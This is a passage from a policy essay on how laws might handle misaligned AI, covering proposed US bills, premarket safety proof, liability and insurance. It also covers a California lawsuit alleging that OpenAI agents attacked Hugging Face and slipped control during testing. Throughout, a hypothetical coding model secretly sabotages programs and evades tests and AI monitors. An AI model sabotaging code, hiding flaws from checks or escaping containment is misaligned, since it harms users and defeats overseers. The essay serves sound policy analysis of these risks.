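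If the secretary then blocked the model, the result in court would depend on wording that nobody outside the negotiations had seen. Whichever side had to prove that the model was safe or unsafe would lose, but a judge who asked only whether the secretary's decision was reasonable would probably uphold it. A power to request proof therefore does not by itself put the burden of proof on the developer, in the way that Britain's workplace safety law puts it on the employer. The senators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests, which matters because whoever designs the tests largely determines what counts as proof.

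In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before it could block a model. Three weaknesses in an earlier version of the coding model would not be enough. This requirement would protect developers from officials who act on a hunch, a reasonable concern after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. But if a model's misalignment is hidden, the government may be unable to prove that a catastrophe is imminent until one has begun.

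The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July, would mainly require safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the July version would also allow emergency orders, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer that ignored an order for 30 days could owe $300 million, a much stronger deterrent than a state fine of $1 million. Willful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

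Revisions in November provide for specific corrective orders. Such an order could require the coding company to have a separate tool check every program before a customer runs it. The order would avoid the vagueness that made the FTC's order against LabMD unenforceable, and the government could use the company's logs to prove that it disobeyed.

Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, wanted the bill to cover containment as well. A duty to keep a model inside its test environment is much easier to apply than a duty to align it, because network records show whether it got out. The developer might still answer that the escape was unavoidable, so Congress would have to decide whether containment was a duty of result, which any escape would breach regardless of the precautions taken. As of mid-November,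 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

### Proving safety before release

Drug companies and aircraft manufacturers cannot sell a new product until a regulator accepts their evidence that it is safe enough. If AI developers had the same duty, the regulator could refuse the coding company permission because 2,000 clean tests did not establish that its model had stopped sabotaging programs. The regulator would not have to prove anything against the company.

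Aircraft manufacturers provide such proof by measuring how often parts fail and combining the results. Aviation authorities generally expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and checking that directly would take three billion hours of flying. But if two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, engineers can calculate that both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

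An AI developer could attempt a similar calculation by having a second model check the first. If the coding model sabotages 1 in 1,000 programs and the checker misses 1 in 1,000 of those, only one program in a million is sabotaged and gets through. But this works only if the two models fail independently. Models trained on similar data may have the same blind spots, so the checker may miss the weaknesses that the coding model hides well. This matters in practice because METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

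A legislature therefore has to decide what happens when a developer cannot provide the proof. The simplest answer is to keep the model off the market. Everybody then loses its benefits, possibly for years, and customers may turn to a foreign model that nobody has checked. Officials may also become too cautious, since the public blames them when a product they approved does harm but rarely notices when they delay a useful one.

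The authority could instead license a narrower use. It might let customers use the coding model for video games but not for hospital systems, and only if a person reviews each program. The developer would then have to prove that these limits work, which is easier than proving that the model is aligned.

A duty that applies only before release also misses models that developers use or test internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so officials who examined only finished products would not have stopped them. To cover such cases, the law would have to require permission for some tests. But developers rely on testing to gather the evidence that the authority wants, so a more workable rule might require permission only for tests that remove a capable model's safeguards or connect it to the internet.

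### Paying for the harm

Under ordinary liability, a court asks what happened, who was responsible and how much the victim lost, not whether a model is aligned. Victims and governments can often sue under existing law, though legislators can still write special liability rules for AI.

On 16 November 2026, California sued over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the whole public. The laws cited on the complaint's title page do not include SB 53. According to the complaint, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges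 that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It rejects talk of "rogue" AI and has little need to show that the models were misaligned. To prove its argument, it would compare OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing with the company's internal policies and records.

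The state has had difficulty getting those records. The attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI has answered the state's subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. A duty to keep detailed logs and hand them over would help the state as much as a new ground for suing would.

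OpenAI itself has described the problem as misalignment. A spokesperson quoted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) said that the company takes it seriously and that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. The second point is a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant, but if every lab knew that models might behave this way, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The case is at an early stage, and the state still has to prove its allegations.

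Nobody would have a reason to sue for damages during the coding model's first year. Suppose thieves then find one of its hidden weaknesses and use it to steal $40 million from a hospital. The hospital could use its logs to show that the model wrote the faulty program. The developer would answer that the thieves caused the loss, that the hospital should have reviewed the code, and that human programmers make similar mistakes. The developer's contract might also limit what it owes. A strict liability law would spare the hospital from proving carelessness, but the hospital would still have to trace the loss to the model.

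Liability also deters less when the possible harm is greater than the developer's wealth. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected loss is $200 million a year, so society would gain from any precaution that removed the risk for less than that. But a company with only $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. A purely self-interested company would not spend $100 million a year on the precaution.

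Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap by making the company pay a premium that reflects the whole risk. But the insurer would have to estimate the chance of a disaster, and expert estimates, which differ by a factor of 100,000, would be of little use. It could still refuse to cover a developer that gives its models unsupervised access to critical systems.

### A misaligned model that has harmed nobody

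Suppose the coding model is in fact still sabotaging programs, and nobody outside the company knows about the first test.

| Duty | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | A missing examination that the company had promised, or a misleading report | Sabotage that the company never promised to look for |
| Justify precautions on request | A company with no records or no good reason for releasing the model | Sabotage that continues despite reasonable precautions, or that officials never ask about |
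| Prove safety before release | The model itself, if officials refuse inconclusive evidence | Sabotage by a model that convinces officials, or by one that the company uses only internally |
| Pay for harm | Nothing yet | All of the sabotage, until somebody suffers a loss and traces it to the model |

Requiring proof before release is the only one of the four that could reliably keep this model away from customers, but it would also stop many harmless ones. Suppose ten companies apply with identical evidence, three sabotaged programs followed by 2,000 clean ones, and further training has fixed nine of the ten models. The authority can't tell from the test results which model is still bad, so refusing all ten would block nine useful products, while approving all ten would release the one that still sabotages code.

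It could approve all ten on condition that an independent reviewer checks every program before anybody runs it. The reviews would cost money and would not catch everything, but an inspector could tell from the logs whether a company had met the condition.
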